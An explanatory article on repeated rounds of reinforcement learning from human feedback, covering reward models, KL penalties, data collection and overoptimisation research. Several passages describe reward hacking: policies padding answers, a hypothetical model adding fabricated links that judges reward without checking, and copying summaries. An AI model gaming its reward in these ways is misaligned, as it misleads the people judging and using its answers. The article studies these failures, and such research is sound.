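# Repeated rounds of human feedback in language model training, and whether they converge

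## What a round of human feedback is, and what it would mean to converge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is faithful or a joke is funny.

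Developers often repeat the procedure. In each round, they collect people's judgements of the latest model's answers and train on those judgements to produce a new model. Anyone planning a series of rounds has to ask whether the model will eventually settle and, if it does, whether people would be happy with the result. The answers depend largely on what happens within a single round.

### One round on one prompt

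Take the prompt "Why does my bread come out dense?" The model that receives it has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and has then learned to imitate example answers, a step that researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The result is the SFT model. It does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. It is a probability distribution over possible answers, and in that role it goes by the name of the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Two samples from it might be:

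- Answer A: "Most likely the dough has not risen for long enough. Leave it until it has roughly doubled in size, then bake it."
- Answer B: "Bread can be dense for many reasons, including the flour, the yeast, the water and the oven."

A person reads two responses, A and B, and picks A. This choice is a comparison, and it carries very little information because it does not record how much better A is, or why. Developers still ask for comparisons because people make them more consistently than they give scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found this with short video clips. With text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training as the raters adjusted to the model's changing output.

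One comparison is of no use alone, so developers collect thousands. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 of them, all on summaries of Reddit posts. From such a collection the developer trains a reward model, which is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns a pair of scores into a prediction about which answer a person will choose:

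$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the predicted probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, because only the gaps matter. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

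Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. In the bread example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so the scores change most when the reward model gave the recorded choice a low probability.

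In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that the whole method assumes that a numerical score can represent what a user wants and that a machine learning model can approximate that score. The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that people's mistakes vanish as the gap between two answers' scores widens. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. For a gap of 5, their version predicts 94% agreement, while the plain formula predicts over 99%.

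The last step trains the policy. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of the answers that scored well. People take no part in this step, which makes the method affordable. Stiennon and colleagues ran this step for a million summaries, about fifteen for every comparison in their dataset.

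The algorithm does not chase the score alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward when the policy $\pi$ answers prompts drawn from the collection $D$. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the SFT model. The distance is measured by KL divergence, which is the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ over the policy's own answers, in units called nats. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per nat. Suppose training raises the probability of answer A from 1% to 20%. The ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.05 the algorithm deducts about 0.15 from A's score.

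Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 in their main runs, and their larger policy ended about 14 nats from its SFT model. A typical summary from the policy was roughly a million times more probable than it had been under the SFT model, yet the penalty was only 0.7 points of reward. They say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

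Some developers skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Under the objective above, each reward function has one best policy, so the policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference model's, can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer then trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. DPO still learns from a fixed set of comparisons, though, and the paper leaves open how the problem described next would appear in DPO.

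### Why one round is not enough

The reward model in the bread example learned from answers that the SFT model wrote. Training against that reward model produces a policy that writes different answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the reward model then scores answers from outside the distribution it learned on, and that more of the policy's output falls outside that distribution the further the policy moves.

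Suppose that among the SFT model's answers about baking, the longer ones usually contained more useful advice, and people usually picked them. A reward model could fit those choices well by giving points for length. The policy would then learn to write longer answers, until they reached lengths that the SFT model almost never produced and that people would have found tedious. The comparisons include no such answers, so the reward model's training gives it no reason to score them lower. Stiennon and colleagues found evidence of this bias when they had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

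Errors of this kind matter more because training leads the policy to them more often than chance would. Training pushes the policy towards high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the developer optimises, the more overrated answers the policy produces.

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that people would report stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says that optimising a fixed reward model almost always improves the score, but people find the answers better only for an initial period, after which they often get worse. Stiennon and colleagues had shown this pattern with human judges in 2020. They trained policies against one of their earlier reward models, with varying degrees of optimisation, and asked labelers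 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation people liked them less than the reward model predicted. At the heaviest levels, the model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

A larger $\beta$ holds the policy back from that region but also reduces the improvement. The other remedy is to collect the missing evidence by having people compare answers that the new policy writes, and to train the reward model on those comparisons as well. This is the reason for a second round, and also for a third, because the second round produces another new policy with answers of its own. According to Wolf and colleagues, repeating the rounds might cure overoptimisation, only postpone it, or bring it back each time in a different form.

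### From continuous feedback to weekly rounds

Researchers saw the need for fresh comparisons before anyone applied the method to large language models. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. While the agent acted, people compared clips of its behaviour one or two seconds long, and a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. In one test the researchers gathered every comparison at the start of training. On the tennis-like game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played volleys that repeated the same sequence endlessly. The comparisons were out of date by the time the agent played this way. Careless judging cannot explain the volleys, because the judge in this test was a program that knew the true score and never made a mistake.

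Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and hired labelers who picked the best of four samples. In their continuous setting, labelers judged the current policy's output throughout training, the team retrained the reward model nineteen times after the first fit, and the run paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Continuous labeling seemed to help with summaries but made little difference to simpler style tasks. It was also very hard to operate, because a bug in any one part broke the whole run, and by the time the labeling company had identified a poor worker, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers concluded that the sensible middle course was to work in batches: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect another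 batch from the new policy.

Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches the following year, retraining on all the labels collected so far. Their first reward model learned from 10,790 comparisons, which involved only summaries written by humans or by an early SFT model. The data for the second included 1,426 comparisons with summaries that the first reward model had scored highest out of eight, so the first model influenced the second's training data. The team had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from, and it changed its training settings and cleaned its data along the way, so we cannot tell from its results what each extra batch contributed.

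*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gave crowdworkers updated models roughly every week for about five weeks, and proposes repeating the process indefinitely.

### Four senses of "converge"

Convergence can mean at least four things in repeated rounds of human feedback, and a developer would check each one differently.

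- Stability: the model stops changing. After another round the policy gives each answer about the same probability as before, so the KL divergence between one round's policy and the next is close to zero.
- Plateau: measured gains run out. Judges who compare the new model's answers with the previous model's choose each about half the time.
- Agreement: the reward model predicts the judges' choices on answers that the current policy writes. Perfect prediction is out of reach, because judges differ among themselves. Two labelers in the training data of Stiennon and colleagues chose the same summary 72% of the time.
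- Endorsement: the model gives the answers that people would approve of on reflection, after checking the facts and thinking the matter over.

One of these can easily hold without the others. A model on a plateau can keep changing by trading one phrasing for another that people like equally well. A model can also be stable for a bad reason. Wolf and colleagues warn that a policy trained from its predecessor may lose so much variety that later rounds have nothing to optimise. And a reward model can agree with the judges about the current answers even when those answers could be much better.

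All the others can hold without endorsement. In the bread example, suppose that judges respond to the quality of the advice but also give the equivalent of one extra point to any answer that ends with a link to a baking guide. The model invents these links, which lead nowhere, and the judges do not click on them. Between two answers with the same advice, the one with a link wins 73% of the time. The reward model learns this preference correctly, and the policy starts to add a link to every answer.

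In the next round both answers in nearly every pair carry a link, so the judges choose based on the advice alone, and the reward model predicts their choices about as well as anything could. After some further rounds the advice is as good as this model can make it. The judges split evenly between the new model and the old one, and the policy stops changing. Stability, plateau and agreement all hold, but every answer contains a fabricated link that any of the judges would have marked down after clicking on it. More comparisons from the same people, working in the same way, would not help, because they would keep giving the extra point for a link without checking it.

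Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward honest answers, but the workers still often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work.

Ziegler and colleagues found a larger case in a summarising model that mostly copied. It lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers saw a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labelers were judging, and they suspected that some labelers looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy.

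That case is less clear-cut than that of the invented links. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked thirty summaries by each model on each of the two datasets. They found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. A reader who cares most about not being misled might endorse the copying model after long thought.

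A little evidence suggests that endorsement on reflection is definite enough to serve as a target. When the researchers on the Stiennon team judged pairs of summaries separately, they agreed with one another between about 65% and 80% of the time, depending on how hard the pair was. On pairs they had discussed together, they agreed about 95% of the time, so reflection can remove some of the disagreement. But these were colleagues who had drafted the labeling instructions themselves, and discussion can produce agreement by persuasion as well as by correcting mistakes.

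## Collecting comparisons from the current model

Each round starts with pairs of answers for people to judge, and the developer has to decide which models write them. Sampling both answers from the latest policy is useful because those are the answers on which the reward model most needs correcting. But training makes a policy's answers more alike, so the two can be too similar for a judge to choose between. Developers have therefore also used older versions of the policy, the best of many samples, and a second model made deliberately different. They also have to pick the prompts and decide how many comparisons to gather before they retrain.

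### How Anthropic gathered its data

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from three kinds of model in turn, nearly all with 52 billion parameters. The first was a language model trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Crowdworkers made about 44,000 comparisons of its answers for helpfulness, which the team called the base data. The team then used a reward model trained on the base data for rejection sampling. The language model wrote several answers to each message, usually sixteen, and the workers saw only high-scoring ones. This added 52,000 comparisons. Finally, the workers talked to policies trained with reinforcement learning. The team replaced these policies about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

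The team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on the whole collection instead of continuing to train the previous ones. It expected judgements of high-scoring answers from the latest policies to correct the reward model where the earlier data was sparsest.

The workers wrote the prompts themselves. They held open-ended conversations, saw two answers at each turn, and continued from the one they picked. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. The prompts changed along with the model, since each later message replied to an answer that a model had just written. For the reinforcement learning step, the team had a language model write 369,000 more prompts in the workers' style, and found that training on these was about as efficient as training on the originals.

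In a separate collection on harmful requests, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of the two answers, so each conversation became more harmful as it went on. After the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so the reward model could learn only what to avoid. Early policies gave stock replies, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues recommend having workers choose the better answer instead, so that the comparisons also cover good replies.

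In the last phase, the team often collected comparisons from several policies at once, some from different points in the same training run and some from different weeks. The two answers a worker compared could come from the same policy or from two. Reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, so a single policy would supply pairs from an ever smaller range. The team mixed policies to counter this, but said only that the mixture "perhaps" improved diversity. Comparisons between policies also showed whether the newer ones were better.

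### Fresh and old data in equal amounts

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to one trained only on the base and rejection-sampled data. But the weekly policies also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, including a reward model with twice the context length, so this result alone does not show that fresh comparisons are more useful.

Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on an even mix of the three sources, about 15,000 from each, keeping the amount of data the same. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, for helpfulness only and with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared versions of the two policies from several points in training and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mix.

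This is good evidence that comparing two strong answers can be more useful than comparing two weak ones, but it is weaker evidence for weekly rounds. Only a third of the mix came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and another third came from rejection sampling, which needs no retrained policy. An additional run trained only on base and rejection-sampled data would have separated the effect of stronger answers from the effect of weekly rounds.

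The judges may also have changed. About twenty people produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the team selected its regular workers from the most prolific, mainly for the quality and variety of their writing. The team believed that the workers probably got better over the project. If so, the newer comparisons came from better judges as well as better models, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

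### Why better answers are harder to judge

After the last round, the team tested its final reward model on held-out comparisons from each source. The model predicted 74% of the workers' choices on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampled data and 67% on the data from the weekly policies. All three scores come from a single model trained on all three sources, so the decline does not show that the reward model got worse.

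The Bradley-Terry formula shows how a reward model's accuracy can drop even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose every pair in a test set had the same gap in quality and the reward model always scored the better answer higher. It would still be wrong whenever a person picked the other answer. Its accuracy would be 74% with a gap of 1.05 and 67% with a gap of 0.71. Gaps may be smaller when a stronger language model writes the answers, because both may be right and differ only in emphasis, whereas one of two answers from a weak model is often plainly wrong.

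Bai and colleagues checked this by keeping only the pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold. The reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They attribute this partly to the smaller gaps between answers, but also note that telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability and that very good answers are rare in the data, which gives the reward model fewer to learn from. Collecting more comparisons of strong answers would help with the rarity, but not with pairs that really are close in quality.

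Close pairs also make each judgement less informative. In the simplified case above, finding out which of two answers people prefer would take about twice as many judgements at 67% as at 74%. The team expected diminishing returns once policies scored highly enough, but it also took the falling accuracy as a hopeful sign that the weekly policies were supplying better answers. The numbers are consistent with both diminishing returns and better answers. The workers' judgements were also noisy, and on a sample of the earlier data they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The team discarded every comparison where the worker reported the weakest strength of preference, so its reward models were trained on few pairs that a person had called nearly equal.

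### An open recipe with a model as the judge

Few groups outside large companies can pay for thousands of fresh human judgements every week. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that anyone with enough computing power could repeat, and its code and data are public. During the rounds, a reward model chose between the answers without any human judges. It had been trained on public collections of comparisons, in which people had labelled about a third of the pairs and OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labelled the rest.

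The policy started as an SFT model with 8 billion parameters, built on Meta's LLaMA-3. Each of the three rounds went as follows:

1. The current policy wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts that it had not seen in earlier rounds.
2. The reward model scored all eight, and the highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers of one pair. If the two were identical, the researchers dropped the pair.
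3. The researchers added the new pairs to the old ones and trained the policy on all of them with DPO.

The pairing in the second step approximates one used in a convergence theorem. In the theorem, one policy gives the best answers it can based on the evidence so far. A second policy explores by generating answers whose quality is uncertain, while staying fairly close to the first. Nobody can compute the second policy exactly for a language model, so developers approximate it. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic did so by pairing models from different points in training, and Meta did so for Llama 2 by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

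Rejection sampling, which keeps the best of $n$ samples, explores only mildly. The KL divergence of the winning answers from the policy's own distribution is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 1.2 nats for eight samples and 1.8 for sixteen. The summarising policy of Stiennon and colleagues ended about 14 nats from its SFT model. Rejection sampling therefore finds better answers among those the policy already tends to write, but it cannot show judges the kind of answer that appears only after heavy training.

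RLHFlow's code repository, *Online RLHF* (2024), gives percentage scores after each round of a later run, which started from an SFT model with more training.

| Benchmark | SFT model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 53.9 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.0 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 41.1 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
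| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 83.4 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 63.4 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.8 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 12.7 | – | – | 31.3 |

In the top three rows, each round added less than the one before. TruthfulQA rose by 5.6 points, then 3.8, then 1.4. General knowledge scores barely changed, and programming scores fell before recovering. Three rounds are too few to establish a plateau, and most of these tests have fixed correct answers, so they don't measure what people prefer in conversation. AlpacaEval comes closest to measuring that, because a version of GPT-4 judges the model's answers against GPT-4's own, but the repository gives that score only for the start and the end. Over the same period, the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,175 to 2,157 tokens.

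The choice of judge had a large effect. In the original run, the policy won 31.3% of its length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons. Replacing the original reward model with UltraRM, a public one with a stronger preference for long answers, lowered the win rate to 20.7%. Keeping the original reward model but subtracting a small penalty for each character made the answers about 40% shorter and raised the win rate to 38.1%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the same penalty lowered the win rate from 29.1% to 22.1%.

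These results test only half of the case for fresh comparisons. The policy learned from pairs it had recently written, but the reward model stayed the same from round to round, so its errors could not be corrected. If it overrated long answers in the first round, it still overrated them in the third, when the policy was writing more of them. In addition, Dong and colleagues trained the conventional baseline on a different public dataset, so any gap between the two policies reflects the difference in data as well as the repeated rounds.

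### What makes a pair informative

The reward model's training rule shows why some comparisons are wasted. Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model had given that choice probability $p$. The comparison changes the reward model's parameters in proportion to

$$(1-p)\,\big[\nabla r(x,A) - \nabla r(x,B)\big]$$

where $\nabla r(x,A)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise A's score. If A and B both blame the rising time for the dense bread and differ by one word, raising A's score also raises B's. The two terms in the brackets nearly cancel and the reward model learns almost nothing. A comparison is also wasted if the outcome was never in doubt. When A is sensible and B is gibberish, $p$ is close to 1 and the factor in front is close to zero.

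A good pair contains answers that differ, and the reward model cannot yet predict which one people will prefer. The model may predict an even split either because it has not learned people's preference or because people are divided between two good answers. In the second case, more comparisons will keep splitting evenly, so the developer needs a way to tell the two cases apart.

One way is to train many reward models, or one model with many output layers, and see whether they disagree. If they all predict that people will pick A half the time, opinion is probably divided. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is the same, but a single judgement would show which half is closer to the truth. The variance of the predictions is zero in the first case and 0.16 in the second. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used this variance to choose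 pairs, with a hundred small networks on top of one shared language model. For a prompt that asked whether a remark about water-rich vegetables was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Researchers had tried related methods earlier. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) compared several ways of choosing pairs of answers. In the simplest, which it called passive exploration, the language model just writes two answers. The most successful, double Thompson sampling, picks one of many reward models at random, takes the answer that model scores highest, and then repeats the draw for the second answer. It reached high performance with far fewer judgements, but the researchers updated only the reward model, not the language model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) argued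 that the methods which did update the language model relied on passive exploration, with nothing to encourage novel or varied answers, and proposed adding that encouragement to the training itself.

### Updating after every 64 choices

Small rounds of comparisons keep the data close to what the current policy writes, but each round requires another training run. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four procedures on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each. The prompts covered subjects from coding to creative writing.

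- Offline: the SFT model writes every answer, and the researchers then train one reward model and one policy.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 comparisons they train a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, and the new policy writes the next answers.
- Online: they adjust the existing reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the judge sees two of them at random.
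- Exploring: the same as online, except that the judge sees the pair on which the hundred small networks disagree most.

All three alternatives did better than offline training, and the exploring version did best. It matched the offline policy trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. The researchers say earlier work on active exploration had reported reducing the data needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

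Frequent updates also made training unstable, and earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In the basic version of this method, the training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so the signals for the two answers in a pair are equal and opposite. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse without slowing the learning. Online training without a reward model improved somewhat on offline training, but did not perform as well as the version with one.

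The tenfold saving was measured in a simulation, where a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, took the place of people. It chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner's own reward model also assumes. Those probabilities never shifted through fatigue or changing standards, as people's can. The same model also scored the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well. The saving also combines the effects of two changes, because the exploring procedure differs from the offline one both in updating continually and in choosing its pairs.

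The paper also projects that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. That claim needs more caution because it extends the offline curve to five thousand times the largest amount of data in the experiment. The extension uses a fitted formula in which the distance from a perfect win rate shrinks as a power of the number of comparisons. The two stated matches, 20,000 for 200,000 and a million for a billion, imply that the exponent is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring procedure as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, with the same match at 20,000, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold.

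### Random pairs as a rival

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that selecting pairs was hardly better than picking them at random. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, on prompts about helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions. They compared random pairs of the current policy's answers with pairs selected in two steps. The selection method first chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest gap in a score computed from the policy's own probabilities. The judges were again models, ranging from a small reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. Selection did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the SFT model, and each cycle took about twenty times as long.

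Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers vary enough, and in useful enough ways, for it to learn most of what it needs from random pairs. If they are right, a developer who collects fresh comparisons has already obtained most of the benefit. But their selection rule, which favours pairs with a large gap in score, differs sharply from the one that worked in the DeepMind experiment. A large gap means that the policy already strongly favours one answer, so the judge's choice is informative mainly when the policy is confidently wrong. The rule screens out near-copies but tends to keep pairs whose outcome is predictable. The researchers tested no other rule and had no separate reward model to represent uncertainty. Their result is therefore strong evidence against that rule but only weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement.

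Exploration does not inherently require the extra time either. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy generated sixteen answers per prompt whether or not the program then chose among them. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the hundred small networks that ranked those pairs added less than 5% to the reward model's size. When people supply the judgements, a developer may accept much more computation than that to save a few thousand judgements.

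Selection did protect one model from damage. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, it changed by less than half a point. The runs behind these averages varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, because only some of the runs on random pairs collapsed. The difference between random and selected pairs was much smaller for the Llama and Qwen models they trained on the same task. The judge's preferences were a poor indicator of the damage. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of their comparisons even though their benchmark accuracy fell by over ten points.

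## Retraining the reward model and choosing where the policy restarts

After collecting a new batch of comparisons, the developer makes three decisions before training again. The developer can train the reward model on the newest comparisons alone or on those from every round so far. The policy can then train against the newest reward model or a combination of new and old ones. Its training can start from the SFT model, the last round's policy, or somewhere between the two. Each decision affects how far the policy can move before its answers get worse. Researchers first measured that decline in a single round.

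### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Researchers call such a stand-in a gold reward model, and its scores count as the truth within the experiment. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and checked the policy's answers with the gold model along the way.

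The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, one for reinforcement learning and one for picking the best of $n$ samples:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The gold score peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = 4.48$, or 20 nats, where the gain is 1.79 standard deviations of the gold score. The gain shrinks to 0.79 at 100 nats and to zero at 148 nats. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.35, the peak moves to 41 nats and the gain there rises to 2.24.

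In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

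Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as the overlong advice about bread. Ordinary noise in the scores instead lowers $a$. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, on average only half of any rise in the reward model's score reflects better answers, however near the policy is to the SFT model.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance, so the penalty worked like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The decline also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and found that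 it fit well. A simple quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what repeated rounds would do. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each step. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gain is

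$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the example above, a policy that travels to $d = 10$ gains 0.79 in one step, 3.56 in two, 5.18 in three, and 6.33 in four. Each extra retraining adds less than the one before, but the formula sets no upper limit on the total gain. The researchers did not run the rounds themselves, and they expected the formula to break down once the steps became short enough.

The prediction assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy, and that each new reward model is as reliable around that policy as the first reward model was around the SFT model. Wolf and colleagues tested both assumptions.

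### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating training from human feedback. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, always starting from the same base model, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four.

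They set the KL penalty coefficient at 0.0001. This subtracted only 0.02 points of reward from a policy 200 nats from its starting point, whereas the coefficient of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used would have subtracted 10. The policies could therefore overoptimise, which makes the differences between the options easy to see but probably exaggerates them for a developer who keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Pooling, for instance, helped most between 50 and 200 nats, but Stiennon and colleagues' summarising policy reached only about 14.

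| Decision | Option | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest round only | Much better than a single round |
| | Equal sample from every round, total held at one round's size | Slightly better than newest only |
| | All rounds pooled | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward | Newest reward model | Similar to the two averages below with small reward models |
| | Average of all rounds' scores | Close to pooling with larger reward models |
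| | Lowest of all rounds' scores | Close to pooling with larger reward models |
| | One model with averaged weights | Similar to the newest alone |
| Policy start | SFT model | Most robust |
| | Between the last start and the last policy | Steady gains, but the worst runs did not recover |
| | Last policy | Did not recover from early overoptimisation |

Beyond a distance of about 200 nats, the first round's policy had a negative gold score, which is worse than no training on comparisons at all. When training restarted from the SFT model, the fourth round's policies scored above zero at those distances, whichever comparisons the reward model had learned from.

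### Why pooling did best

Pooling gives the reward model more data as well as older data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from four times as many comparisons as the one trained on only the newest round. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total fixed and drew equally from every round, most of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. So the old comparisons seem to have helped mainly by increasing the amount of data, and four thousand new ones might have worked as well or better. But a developer who pays people for comparisons already has the old ones, and reusing them takes only extra training time.

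The amount of data may have mattered more than usual in this experiment. One round supplied 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, and pooling raised the total above it. That threshold came from other models and prompts, so it may not apply exactly. Still, pooling would probably help less for a developer who collects 50,000 comparisons a round.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They repeated the single-round experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing comparisons from 1,000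 to 2,000 raises the score about two and a half times as much as increasing them from 3,000 to 4,000.

Their explanation is that training on comparisons resembles picking the best item from a random collection. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ answers is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, so each doubling of $m$ adds less than the last. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, and only a fraction $p$ of those bear on any new prompt. The gain over the starting model can therefore be no larger than

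$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation, and with a tight limit on movement, more comparisons gain nothing.

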